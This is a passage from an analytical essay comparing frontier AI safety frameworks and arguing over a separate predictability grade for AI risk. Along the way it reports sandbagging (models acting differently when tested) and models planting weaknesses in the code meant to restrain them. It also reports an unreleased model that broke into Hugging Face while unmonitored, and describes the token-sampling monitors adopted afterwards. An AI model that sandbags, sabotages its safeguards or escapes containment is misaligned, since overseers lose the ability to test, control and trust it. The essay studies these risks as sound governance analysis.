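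Those reports express likelihood in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". *Misalignment* means that a model has goals or habits its developer did not intend, and it is "pervasive" if it is present generally rather than only in certain contexts. Four lines of evidence support the claim, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent. If a model could hide its goals in every test Anthropic has, the evidence from earlier models and from current ones might be wrong for the same reason.

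People can't compare "unlikely" with "very unlikely" until they agree on what the words mean, whereas an aviation regulator can directly compare one failure in ten million flight hours with one in a billion. But the claim does cover a hazard that nobody has observed, which most risk grids do not. It is close to the catch-all category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list of scenarios.

### Does a risk have to be measurable?

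OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely follow the capability that makes the harm possible.
- *Severe*: the harm would meet the company's definition of severe harm.
- *Net new*: nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with tools such as those available in 2021.
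- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly put it right.

Two of these criteria, "severe" and "instantaneous or irremediable", concern severity. "Plausible" requires only that the harm be possible, however unlikely. None of the criteria concerns how predictable the model is, but requiring risks to be "measurable" can make the least predictable ones less likely to qualify.

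Capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria go into *Research Categories*. One is *sandbagging*, in which a model makes tests misleading by behaving differently in them than in real use. Another is undermining safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in the code that is supposed to restrain the model. The other three are acting alone over long periods, surviving and replicating without help, and assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI says it puts a capability here either because nobody can measure it rigorously yet or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against something else.

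OpenAI's framework has no separate High or Critical threshold for sandbagging, even though a model that behaves differently under test is about as hard to predict from tests as a model can be. If testers suspect sandbagging, they must find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and also turns out to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would still hold. In effect, this kind of unpredictability counts only for models that have reached a High or Critical threshold for severity.

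OpenAI could reply, correctly, that a threshold is useless without a test to show when a model has crossed it. But a company can also act on the absence of a test. The American military does this with software by making programmes that skip the required analysis record a higher risk.

A capability can be measurable even if its effects are unpredictable. OpenAI tracks self-improvement and has tests for it, but describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. A company might measure quite accurately how much a model speeds up research without knowing what that research will produce.

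The "plausible" criterion probably leaves out more. A hazard that nobody has thought of has no known chain of causes, so it cannot become a tracked category or reach a threshold.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had thresholds for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped them in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the new criteria. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical blog post, argues that preparedness requires a company to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since returned to the subject, covering harmful manipulation as well as loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

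### The rewrite of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework, which it said dated mostly from 2023, no longer suited the systems the company was building.

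*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do and added, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected."

OpenAI had already recognised that cyberattacks could be severe. It wrongly forecast what this model could do, and a capability level does not show how reliable the underlying forecast is. This is fairly good evidence that grading severity and capability is not enough. It is weaker evidence for adding a predictability grade, since the grade would have helped only if OpenAI had known that its forecasts were poor. A company that was confident in a wrong forecast might have graded the model as predictable.

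The new precaution is monitoring that samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces. Constantin reports that it should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and that it adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires it for all *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. This monitoring suits a model that might do something unforeseen, but OpenAI still chooses which models to monitor by their capability. It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical.

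### Room for error

Developers can also allow for unpredictability by acting before a model reaches a threshold. Google sets an *alert threshold* below each critical level as a warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is no longer a sufficient buffer, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

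Google does not publish a formula for the gap, but a simple one shows what it has to cover. Let $c$ be the test score at the critical level, $g$ the fastest plausible gain per month and $T$ the number of months between assessments. The alert threshold $a$ should then satisfy

$$a \le c - gT$$

If the critical score is 80, assessments are six months apart and scores could rise by 3 points a month, the alert should be set at 62 or lower. If scores could rise by 5 points a month, it should be set at 50 or lower. Less predictable progress therefore needs a wider gap. But the developer has to choose $g$ in advance, and an ability that jumps from 40 to 80 between two assessments would reach both the alert and critical scores unnoticed.

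Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set this gap as a sixfold buffer in training scale between the models it tested and a dangerous capability. In its first-year review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions, which it thought acceptable because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. A buffer is needed because nobody can predict exactly when a capability will appear, but Anthropic gave up the fixed one because it could not make such predictions well enough to choose its size.

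In February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Instead of relying only on those judgements, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI similarly announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. In both cases, uncertainty about the test result led to extra precautions, although nobody had graded the uncertainty.

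A forecast alone can be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate without significant help from AI, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because the gains multiply, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly improvement. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to turn into a workable test, and it revised the wording in April and July 2026.

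The three companies also come closest to treating unpredictability as a danger in itself when they set this kind of threshold. Anthropic added it in 2024 partly because automated research could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace its ability to evaluate them. OpenAI warns that new risks could emerge faster than its oversight can identify them, and Google warns that society could become less able to manage AI risks in general. However, each company tests a model for the ability that might make later models unpredictable and does not grade how predictable the tested model is.

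The European Union's Code of Practice also calls on developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and to allow for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. It does not specify the size of the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria for risk management, so the margin should appear in that framework.

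The Code counts a model's *propensities*, or what it tends to do, as a source of risk alongside its capabilities. Anthropic covers propensities in its Risk Reports. Google may accept a model that reaches its tracked level for misalignment if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would cause significant harm. Knowing a model's propensities makes it easier to predict, but a propensity doesn't measure unpredictability. A coding agent that plants a security hole in half its programs has a weaker propensity than the one that always does, yet it is harder to predict.

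| | Severity | Likelihood | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed definition of severe harm, two thresholds | Judged after safeguards | Cautious upper limit if a model may be sandbagging; precautions if it cannot rule out a threshold |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk, mostly without figures | Words in Risk Reports | Claims about unknown misalignment; a threshold it can cross by forecast |
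| Google | Severe or significant harm | Judged after safeguards | Alert thresholds below critical levels |
| EU Code of Practice | Characteristics such as reach, speed and irreversibility | Part of the decision on acceptable risk | Safety margin for uncertainty |

### NVIDIA puts predictability into the sum

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, also publishes AI models, and its framework explicitly scores predictability. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process that applied from August 2025. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when the paper was written, but the paper explains how the process would treat one.

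The first stage puts a whole product in one of five classes according to its use, its capabilities and its autonomy. These are some of their examples:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, or no particular industry | Finance, education | Healthcare, transport | Defence and security | None listed |
| Capabilities | Object detection, translation | Text generation | Molecule discovery | Many distinct capabilities | Many undefined capabilities |
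| Autonomy | Only answers requests | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous, with human oversight | Autonomous, without user approval |

The highest of the three results decides the class. Products in class 5 need a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Class 4 products need a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit's leader. For class 3 products, the engineers document their safeguards and test results for periodic review. For classes 1 and 2, they document only the test results.

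A frontier model goes into class 5 because its capabilities are undefined. Simkin and colleagues explain that its open-ended operating domain makes it unpredictable across diverse situations. In the capabilities row, classes 4 and 5 differ only in whether anyone can list what the model does. A defence system gets no higher than class 4 for its use, however deadly it is. Placement in class 5 therefore depends mostly on whether a product is hard to predict or acts without approval, and little on severity.

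Variation between runs can also raise the class. An agent gets 2 for autonomy if it always does the same thing in the same situation, and 3 if its behavior may vary. This makes no difference to a frontier model already in class 5, because only the highest result counts.

Ordinary safeguards do not lower the class. The part of a self-driving car that recognises its surroundings stays in class 3 even if it works perfectly. But NVIDIA can move a model from class 5 to class 4 by testing it in a well-defined domain and technically preventing its use outside that domain. Suppose engineers test a frontier model thoroughly on translating warehouse manuals and put it behind software that rejects every other request. The model still has the same abilities, but the engineers know much more about what it will be doing. It would move to class 4 unless it also acted without approval.

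Restricting a model's use is a sensible way to lower its predictability grade, and is the same idea as Khlaaf's proposal to assess AI only within a stated domain. But the restriction has to stay in place, and NVIDIA offers many models for download. A customer who runs one without the surrounding software could use it for anything. A strict restriction would also remove much of what people pay for in a model sold as general-purpose.

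### Two hazards and an impossible score

In the second stage, engineers score each hazard separately:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

Simkin and colleagues treat the first bracket as severity and the second as "observability". These are the values for each factor:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
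| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Scores range from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). The predictability labels seem to describe how failures are distributed. An agent that makes mistakes only on invoices in foreign currencies would have a localised fault, and one that can make a mistake on any invoice would have a random one. Rabanser and colleagues use unpredictability in the same sense in their work on whether anyone can tell in advance which tasks will fail. This sense does not cover surprise at a new model, and a hazard that nobody has listed gets no score.

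Now compare two invented hazards. A hospital's AI agent has a low probability of permanently deleting all the patient records. It would do so instantly, everyone would notice, and it could happen only during one known operation. The score is

$$2 \times (2 + 2) \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 8$$

A writing assistant has a high probability of slowly drifting into a slightly stiff style and then recovering after a few minutes. The fault is latent, so nobody notices it, and it strikes at random. The score is

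$$4 \times (0.5 + 0.5) \times (2 + 2) = 16$$

The stiff prose scores twice as high as the lost records, partly because the factors are multiplied, so high frequency and poor observability can make up for a trivial harm. The severity bracket also omits how many people are harmed and what happens to them. Losing one patient's records would score the same as losing a million patients' records, and a death would get the same severity score as a deleted shopping list if both were permanent and instantaneous.

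The frequency scale is also narrow, so a hazard with a high probability gets only four times the score of one with a very low probability, even if it is a million times more likely.

Because the formula adds detectability to predictability, predictability counts for less when a fault is latent, which is when knowing in advance where it will strike would be most useful. If a fault is easy to detect, going from localised to random raises the second bracket from 1 to 2.5, which multiplies the risk by 2.5. If the fault is latent, the same change raises the bracket from 2.5 to 4 and multiplies the risk by only 1.6. A latent fault in one known place also gets the same 2.5 as an obvious fault that can strike anywhere, although engineers could avoid the known place.

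Simkin and colleagues give the example of a model that spreads disinformation in response to hostile prompts. They assign it an initial risk of 49, which their scale cannot produce. Each bracket can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, and the frequency is a whole number from 1 to 4. The highest possible score is therefore 64, and the next highest is 48. The example is a template, so the number may be a placeholder.

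The risk of 5 that remains after safeguards is possible. Suppose that the initial score was really 48, from

$$4 \times (2 + 2) \times (2 + 1) = 48$$

Blocking hostile prompts could reduce the frequency to 1, limiting the number of requests could make the onset gradual, and invisible watermarks could make the output less hard to detect. The new score would be

$$1 \times (2 + 0.5) \times (1 + 1) = 5$$

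These safeguards leave the predictability grade at 1. To improve it, Simkin and colleagues recommend restricting the model's purpose and inputs, banning some uses in the licence, and limiting functions such as web browsing, long tasks and setting its own sub-goals. As in the first stage, engineers can make the model more predictable by giving it less to do, without understanding it any better.

NVIDIA's framework shows that a company can include predictability in a risk assessment, but it is weak evidence for using this formula to do so. The score combines the predictability grade with four others, so a manager who sees only the total can't tell what that grade was. The first stage keeps unpredictability more visible, because undefined capabilities alone can put a model in the top class, and the model must then go to a committee.

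### How twelve frameworks scored

In work led by SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frontier AI safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion:

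| Part of risk management | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Companies could raise the low median scores for governance and safeguards a lot by copying one another. Copying would help much less in risk analysis and evaluation, because even the best practices combined score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that are still in development.

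The scores were low partly because every company got less than 25% for defining its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept. The researchers wanted a probability and a severity, but often found words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They mostly tested for dangers they had listed in advance, and few described how they would find new ones.

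California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording may therefore soon matter in court, because it is hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to act "as appropriate."

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment appears in the text, not its quality or whether the company keeps it, and they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. They graded the companies before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and before Google added its tracked levels, so those two companies' scores may be out of date. The benchmark was SaferAI's own, so a company that disagreed with it could score badly for that reason alone.

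That benchmark treats unpredictability much as the Code of Practice does. Stelling and colleagues want developers to build safety margins into their thresholds and decide on safeguards in advance, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They do not ask for a separate grade for unpredictability, and they define risk tolerance only by probability and severity.

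## Arguments for and against a separate predictability axis

The argument for grading a system's predictability apart from the harm it could do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Predictability and severity can vary independently.
2. Nobody can estimate some likelihoods well enough to use them.
3. Unpredictability and severity call for different remedies. Testing and restrictions on use help against unpredictability, while limits on access and damage help against severity.
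4. A scheme that merges the two therefore loses information that people need in order to act.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If severe systems were always unpredictable and mild ones always predictable, a single grade would cover both properties. If analysts always had good likelihoods, an unpredictable system would be one with a wide but known spread of outcomes. If the remedies were the same, people would not need to know whether their problem was severity or unpredictability.

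### One hundred copies

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an AI model for a day, and each copy either does its job or fails. Each copy of model A has a known 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. Model B has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault. If it has the fault, each copy independently has a 10% chance of failing; otherwise, no copy can fail.

The expected number of failures is the same:

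$$\text{A: } 100 \times 0.01 = 1 \qquad \text{B: } 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (100 \times 0.1) = 1$$

The chance of ten or more failures is not:

$$\text{A: } \sum_{k=10}^{100} \binom{100}{k} 0.01^k\, 0.99^{100-k} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-8}$$

$$\text{B: } 0.1 \times \sum_{k=10}^{100} \binom{100}{k} 0.1^k\, 0.9^{100-k} \approx 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.055$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
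| Chance that a given copy fails | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 90% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 18 |

A grid based on the likelihood of failure per copy and the severity of one failure would put both models in the same cell. But a hospital that could cope with one failure and not with ten at once should much prefer model A, while a company that only wanted a day with no failures should prefer model B.

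The models also differ in what testing can do. Suppose the company runs each model 50 times before release and sees no failures. This changes nothing for model A, because the company already knew the chance was 1%. For model B, the probability of the fault falls from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^{50}}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{50}} \approx 0.06\%$$

A single failure would prove that model B had the fault. So 50 runs would show with near certainty whether model B has it, but making model A safer requires improving it or limiting what a failure can do.

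### Probabilities nobody knows

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", meaning chances that people can measure, and "uncertainty", meaning chances that they can't. People facing risk know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, while people facing uncertainty don't, usually because their situation is too unusual to belong to any such group.

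People who know the distribution can remove most of the uncertainty by pooling cases, as a casino does with its bets. Among 10,000 copies of model A, about 100 would fail, give or take ten, and a company could budget for that. Pooling copies of model B doesn't help, because either all of them have the fault or none do. There is still a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about 1,000. To reduce that uncertainty, an insurer would have to cover many different models with independent chances of a fault. The millions of people who use the same chatbot are like the copies of model B, because either all of them are exposed to a fault or none are.

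Strictly, model B is still a case of risk in Knight's sense, because the example gives the probabilities as 90% and 10%. It would be a case of uncertainty if nobody had a basis for those figures, as is usual with a new AI model.

Knight also made a point that counts against a separate axis. When only a single case matters, people act on their estimate in the same way whether or not the chance was measurable. One copy of model A and one copy of model B each have a 1% chance of failing, so a company that needs only one copy for one task has no reason to prefer either. Knight thought sensible people hardly ever treat a case as completely isolated, but he allowed an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake. An AI catastrophe might well be such a case, and then the argument from grouping would do little to support a separate axis.

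Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, nevertheless found that many people do care about the difference, even for a single draw. In one of his thought experiments, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player chooses an urn, draws a ball and wins $100 if it has the winning colour. Most people choose the first urn when red wins, and again when black wins.

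No probability can explain both choices. Let $r$ be the probability that the player assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Choosing the known urn when red wins implies that $r < 1/2$, but choosing it when black wins implies that $1 - r < 1/2$, so $r > 1/2$. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that such behaviour is nonetheless "deliberate and orderly". The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice it violates, was among the people who persisted in it.

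Many people in this position act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. Ellsberg described this with a rule that gives weight $\rho$ to the best estimate and the remaining weight to the worst estimate that still seems reasonable:

$$\text{value} = \rho \times \text{best estimate} + (1 - \rho) \times \text{worst reasonable estimate}$$

Suppose the 10% chance of a fault in model B is only a best guess, and anything up to 40% seems reasonable. Model B's expected number of failures is then 1 on the best guess and 4 at worst. Someone with $\rho = 0.5$ would treat model B as having 2.5 expected failures, and model A as having 1. To use the rule, an assessor must therefore record both the estimate for model B and the confidence in it, even though the rule combines them.

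Ellsberg's urn example is evidence about how people choose, but it does not prove that regulators should choose the same way. A minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them just as reasonable as the majority. Disliking an unknown chance doesn't make the bad outcome more likely.

### What a loss distribution leaves out

A Bayesian could object that none of this requires a new axis. The whole contrast between models A and B came from ordinary probabilities, so anyone who draws the full curve of possible losses, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended, will see the 1 in 18. This is correct, so the example is an argument against using expected loss alone, not against probability theory.

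However, a risk class is a short summary, so somebody has to decide which features of the curve to keep. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. It also notes that the European Union's Code of Practice accepts risk estimates as brief as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". An assessor could truthfully give that estimate for both model A and model B.

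Even the full curve of losses omits how long a test result stays informative. Suppose model C has no permanent fault, but each morning there is a 10% chance that its servers start in a bad state, and on those days every copy fails with probability 10%. For any single day, its loss distribution is identical to model B's. But 50 clean runs today would show that model B is almost certainly sound, while they would not help predict how model C will behave tomorrow. The company should therefore test model B before release and check model C every morning.

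A Bayesian can also reply that a joint distribution over many days and every possible test result would separate model B from model C, because faults persist in only one of them. A complete enough probability model would therefore contain everything that a predictability grade would record. But developers do not have such a model for a frontier system, and a grade for how much testing would help is much easier to produce.

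The result also depends on the starting probabilities. The chance of ten or more failures is 1 in 182 if the chance of a fault in model B is 1% instead of 10%, and 1 in 6 if it is 30%. Two careful analysts could disagree this much before any test, and a reader who saw only one curve would not see the disagreement.

### How rough an estimate can still be useful

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that some likelihoods are unusable. Their paper, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace in which analysts trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident. They accept that nobody can calculate a precise probability for an unprecedented event. Instead, assessors break a scenario into parts, choose likelihood and severity bands that may each span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind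 each choice. They also leave a generous buffer for risks that nobody could foresee.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also recommend comparing likelihood with severity, but note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range rather than a clear threshold.

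Whether a broad range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance of some disaster per year. An estimate between one in 10 million and one in 100,000 spans a factor of 100, but it is good enough because the whole range is below the limit. An estimate between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 is equally wide, but it doesn't show whether the risk is tolerable because the limit falls inside the range. The premise is therefore true of only some hazards. It is probably truest of a loss of human control over AI, for which Ziosi and colleagues say there are no relevant historical data. Asking experts for estimates may be the only option there, but Ziosi and colleagues consider the limits of that technique underexplored for frontier AI.

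### Weitzman and the far end of the curve

Risk estimates tend to be least reliable where the harm is greatest. The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason for this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that uncertainty about how a process works makes extreme outcomes much more probable, and that learning from data does not fully remove this effect.

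If a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a value more than six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion. If an analyst has instead estimated the spread from nine observations, allowing for the error in that estimate replaces the bell curve with Student's *t* distribution. The two curves look similar near the middle, but the chance of such a high value rises to about one in 10,000.

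More data help, but only gradually. As Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out the result, after $n$ observations the probability density of an economic collapse of size $|y|$ falls off as

$$|y|^{-(n+k)}$$

where $k$ is a positive number that reflects the analyst's beliefs before seeing any data. For any finite $n$ this is a fat tail, because a power of $|y|$ eventually shrinks more slowly than the bell curve does.

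Weitzman's climate figures show how little ignorance it takes. Let $S$ be the eventual warming in degrees Celsius when carbon dioxide doubles, and $g$ the strength of the feedbacks that amplify it:

$$S = \frac{1.2}{1 - g}$$

Warming could release more greenhouse gases from soils and wetlands, which Weitzman allowed for by adding 0.067 to $g$. This raises an $S$ of 3 degrees to 3.6, and an $S$ of 10 degrees to 22.6. An analyst who left out this feedback would be nearly right about the typical case but would underestimate the extreme one by more than a factor of two.

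In Weitzman's model, a society facing such a tail should pay almost any price now for a tiny bit of extra security later. He did not mean this literally, and said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). His lasting claim is that how much society should pay depends heavily on assumptions about extreme events that nobody can check.

Another economist, William Nordhaus, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. According to Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, both economists thought nobody knew how unlikely the worst climate outcomes were, but Nordhaus took this as a reason to leave them out of the calculation, while Weitzman took it as a reason to include them. Dethier therefore thinks they disagreed about which possibilities should count in policy advice, a question that more climate data cannot settle directly. A company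 deciding whether to count AI disasters with no known probability faces the same choice.

Millner sorts the criticisms of Weitzman into three groups. Some critics think Weitzman's result is irrelevant to policy. They argue that a willingness to pay any price for the first tiny improvement shows only that society should spend something, and that the best amount may be finite. Millner replies that this assumes the spending is certain to work, which is doubtful if a catastrophe could still happen afterwards. Other critics deny that the tails are fat, and Millner thinks an extended version of the model can be used to answer them too.

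Millner does accept one criticism of Weitzman's model, which is that it treats a total collapse as infinitely bad. If a collapse is extremely but finitely bad, the price is no longer infinite, and the shape of the tail matters fairly little under a plausible range of assumptions. Using the model then requires a judgment about how bad a collapse would be.

This weakens the case for a predictability axis that rests on Weitzman's argument. An analyst who is willing to cap severity can return to expected loss. But that figure combines a guess about the tail with a judgement about the cap, and a reader who sees only the figure cannot dispute either one.

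### Harms nobody has listed

Knight and Weitzman both assumed that people could at least describe what might happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI is a harder case because analysts cannot list all the events that need a probability. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those known to God alone. They also warn about what Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

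Their remedy is to move events systematically from the unimagined group to the imagined one. One team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, and separate insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and what it would cost. An agency adds these figures to the estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the result and orders another story. The model is a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The exercise specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind, because "a terrorist attack" is too vague for an underwriter to estimate losses from.

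Carpenter and colleagues have a formula for what an analyst misses without such an exercise. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly rate of the imagined events, $\xi$ their average cost, and $\pi$ the chance that the analyst would have noticed them anyway. The error in the analyst's estimate of yearly losses is

$$(\pi - 1)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If the events happen on average once every 50 years and cost 100 billion dollars each, the expected loss is 2 billion dollars a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing them would underestimate the yearly loss by an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 billion dollars.

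Dark speculation is a good alternative to a predictability axis for the events it covers. Once a story has a likelihood and a cost, it can go into an ordinary risk assessment. But the underwriters have no real catastrophe to check their estimates against, so their errors may persist. The estimates can also be too high. Carpenter and colleagues call fears "hyperanxiety" when they are so inflated that a regulator might wrongly ban or delay a technology.

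The formula also leaves out any harms that neither analyst has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate how much they have missed. A predictability grade could give some indication of how much remains unimagined. If each new round of stories still produced kinds of harm that nobody had thought of before, the grade should be poor, even if the total of the listed risks was small.

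### Can anyone grade the severity of unknown behaviour?

It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the harm a model would cause without knowing what it will do. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes the uncertainty about frontier models as covering both the likelihood of their effects and the effects themselves, including who will suffer them. On this view, predictability and severity are not independent, because a model that is too unpredictable cannot be graded for severity.

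The reply is that the greatest possible harm often depends on what a system can act on, as with the infusion pump and its single motor. If an agent can spend money only from a prepaid card holding $500, its owner cannot lose more than $500 through its purchases, however strangely it behaves.

This works much less well for a general-purpose model, and least well for one that anyone can download and modify. The severity grade would have to be "unknown, possibly catastrophic", which is how Klinke and Renn described the harms in their Pythia class. So predictability and severity can vary independently in a narrow system with limited access, but they are much harder to separate in the frontier models that people most want to classify.

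Experts can still grade severity when asked, as the 272 in the study by Saeri and colleagues did, but their grades may be incomplete. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on the harms that were easiest to quantify, such as financial losses. Their scale covered ten areas of harm but not harm to AI systems themselves, so they left the risk to AI welfare out of their main comparison. Unlisted harms are therefore a problem for the severity axis too.

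### Do the remedies really differ?

The value of a predictability axis depends on whether it would change what somebody does. A doctor may record several features of a patient's condition separately because each affects the treatment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI risks, citing psychiatric diagnosis as a precedent and discussing management measures for each dimension.

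Sometimes it clearly would. Hägele and colleagues observe that people can often fix an inconsistent failure by running the model again. Suppose a coding agent fails at random on one run in three, and its user can recognise a good result. The chance of at least one good result in three runs is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 96\%$$

If an agent makes the same mistake every time, its developer has to find and correct the cause or stop people from using the agent for that task.

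Some measures reduce both unpredictability and severity. Taking away an agent's access to email makes its behaviour easier to forecast and limits the harm it can do. A spending cap limits the loss but doesn't make the agent's purchases easier to predict. The premise that the two problems need different measures is therefore true of testing, repeated runs and spending caps, but only partly true of restrictions on use.

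Nordhaus argued in the climate debate that asteroid collisions may have a very fat tail, but that the tail makes no difference to policy if nobody can prevent them. A predictability grade would also be useless if no test, restriction or spending cap could change the outcome. This is rarely the case before an AI system's release, because the developer can at least delay it.

### Whose ignorance, and how often it counts

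Unpredictability depends partly on who is making the forecast. A developer, an outside evaluator and a new customer could reasonably give the same model different predictability grades. Critics may conclude that the grade describes the observer and doesn't belong in a classification of systems.

Likelihood also depends on the observer, however, as Kaplan and Garrick's example of the rattlesnake in the mailbox illustrates. A Bayesian can hardly object to this dependence, because Bayesian probabilities also express someone's state of knowledge. The practical solution is to specify the observer. A regulator could define the grade by how well an independent tester, with a stated level of access and budget, can forecast a model's behaviour on tasks the tester has not yet tried.

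A grade defined this way can improve while the model stays the same, so it needs a date. A developer that withheld information from testers would also get a worse grade. That may be a useful incentive to share information, but it means that a poor grade would not always reflect the model itself.

A related objection is that a separate grade counts likelihood twice. Suppose an assessor thinks the chance of an accident is one in 10,000 but reports one in 1,000 because the evidence is limited. If the regulator then demands another tenfold safety margin because the predictability grade is poor, the company must meet a hundredfold margin for the same lack of evidence.

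To avoid this, the assessor can report the estimate without adding a safety margin and describe the evidence separately. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range, such as a 25% to 50% chance that a model will produce inaccurate information, and stating how strong the supporting knowledge is. Decision makers can then allow for weak knowledge once, when they decide. At present, frontier AI developers seem more likely to make the opposite mistake of not allowing for uncertainty at all. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave safety margins out of their thresholds.

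### Good grades for harmful systems

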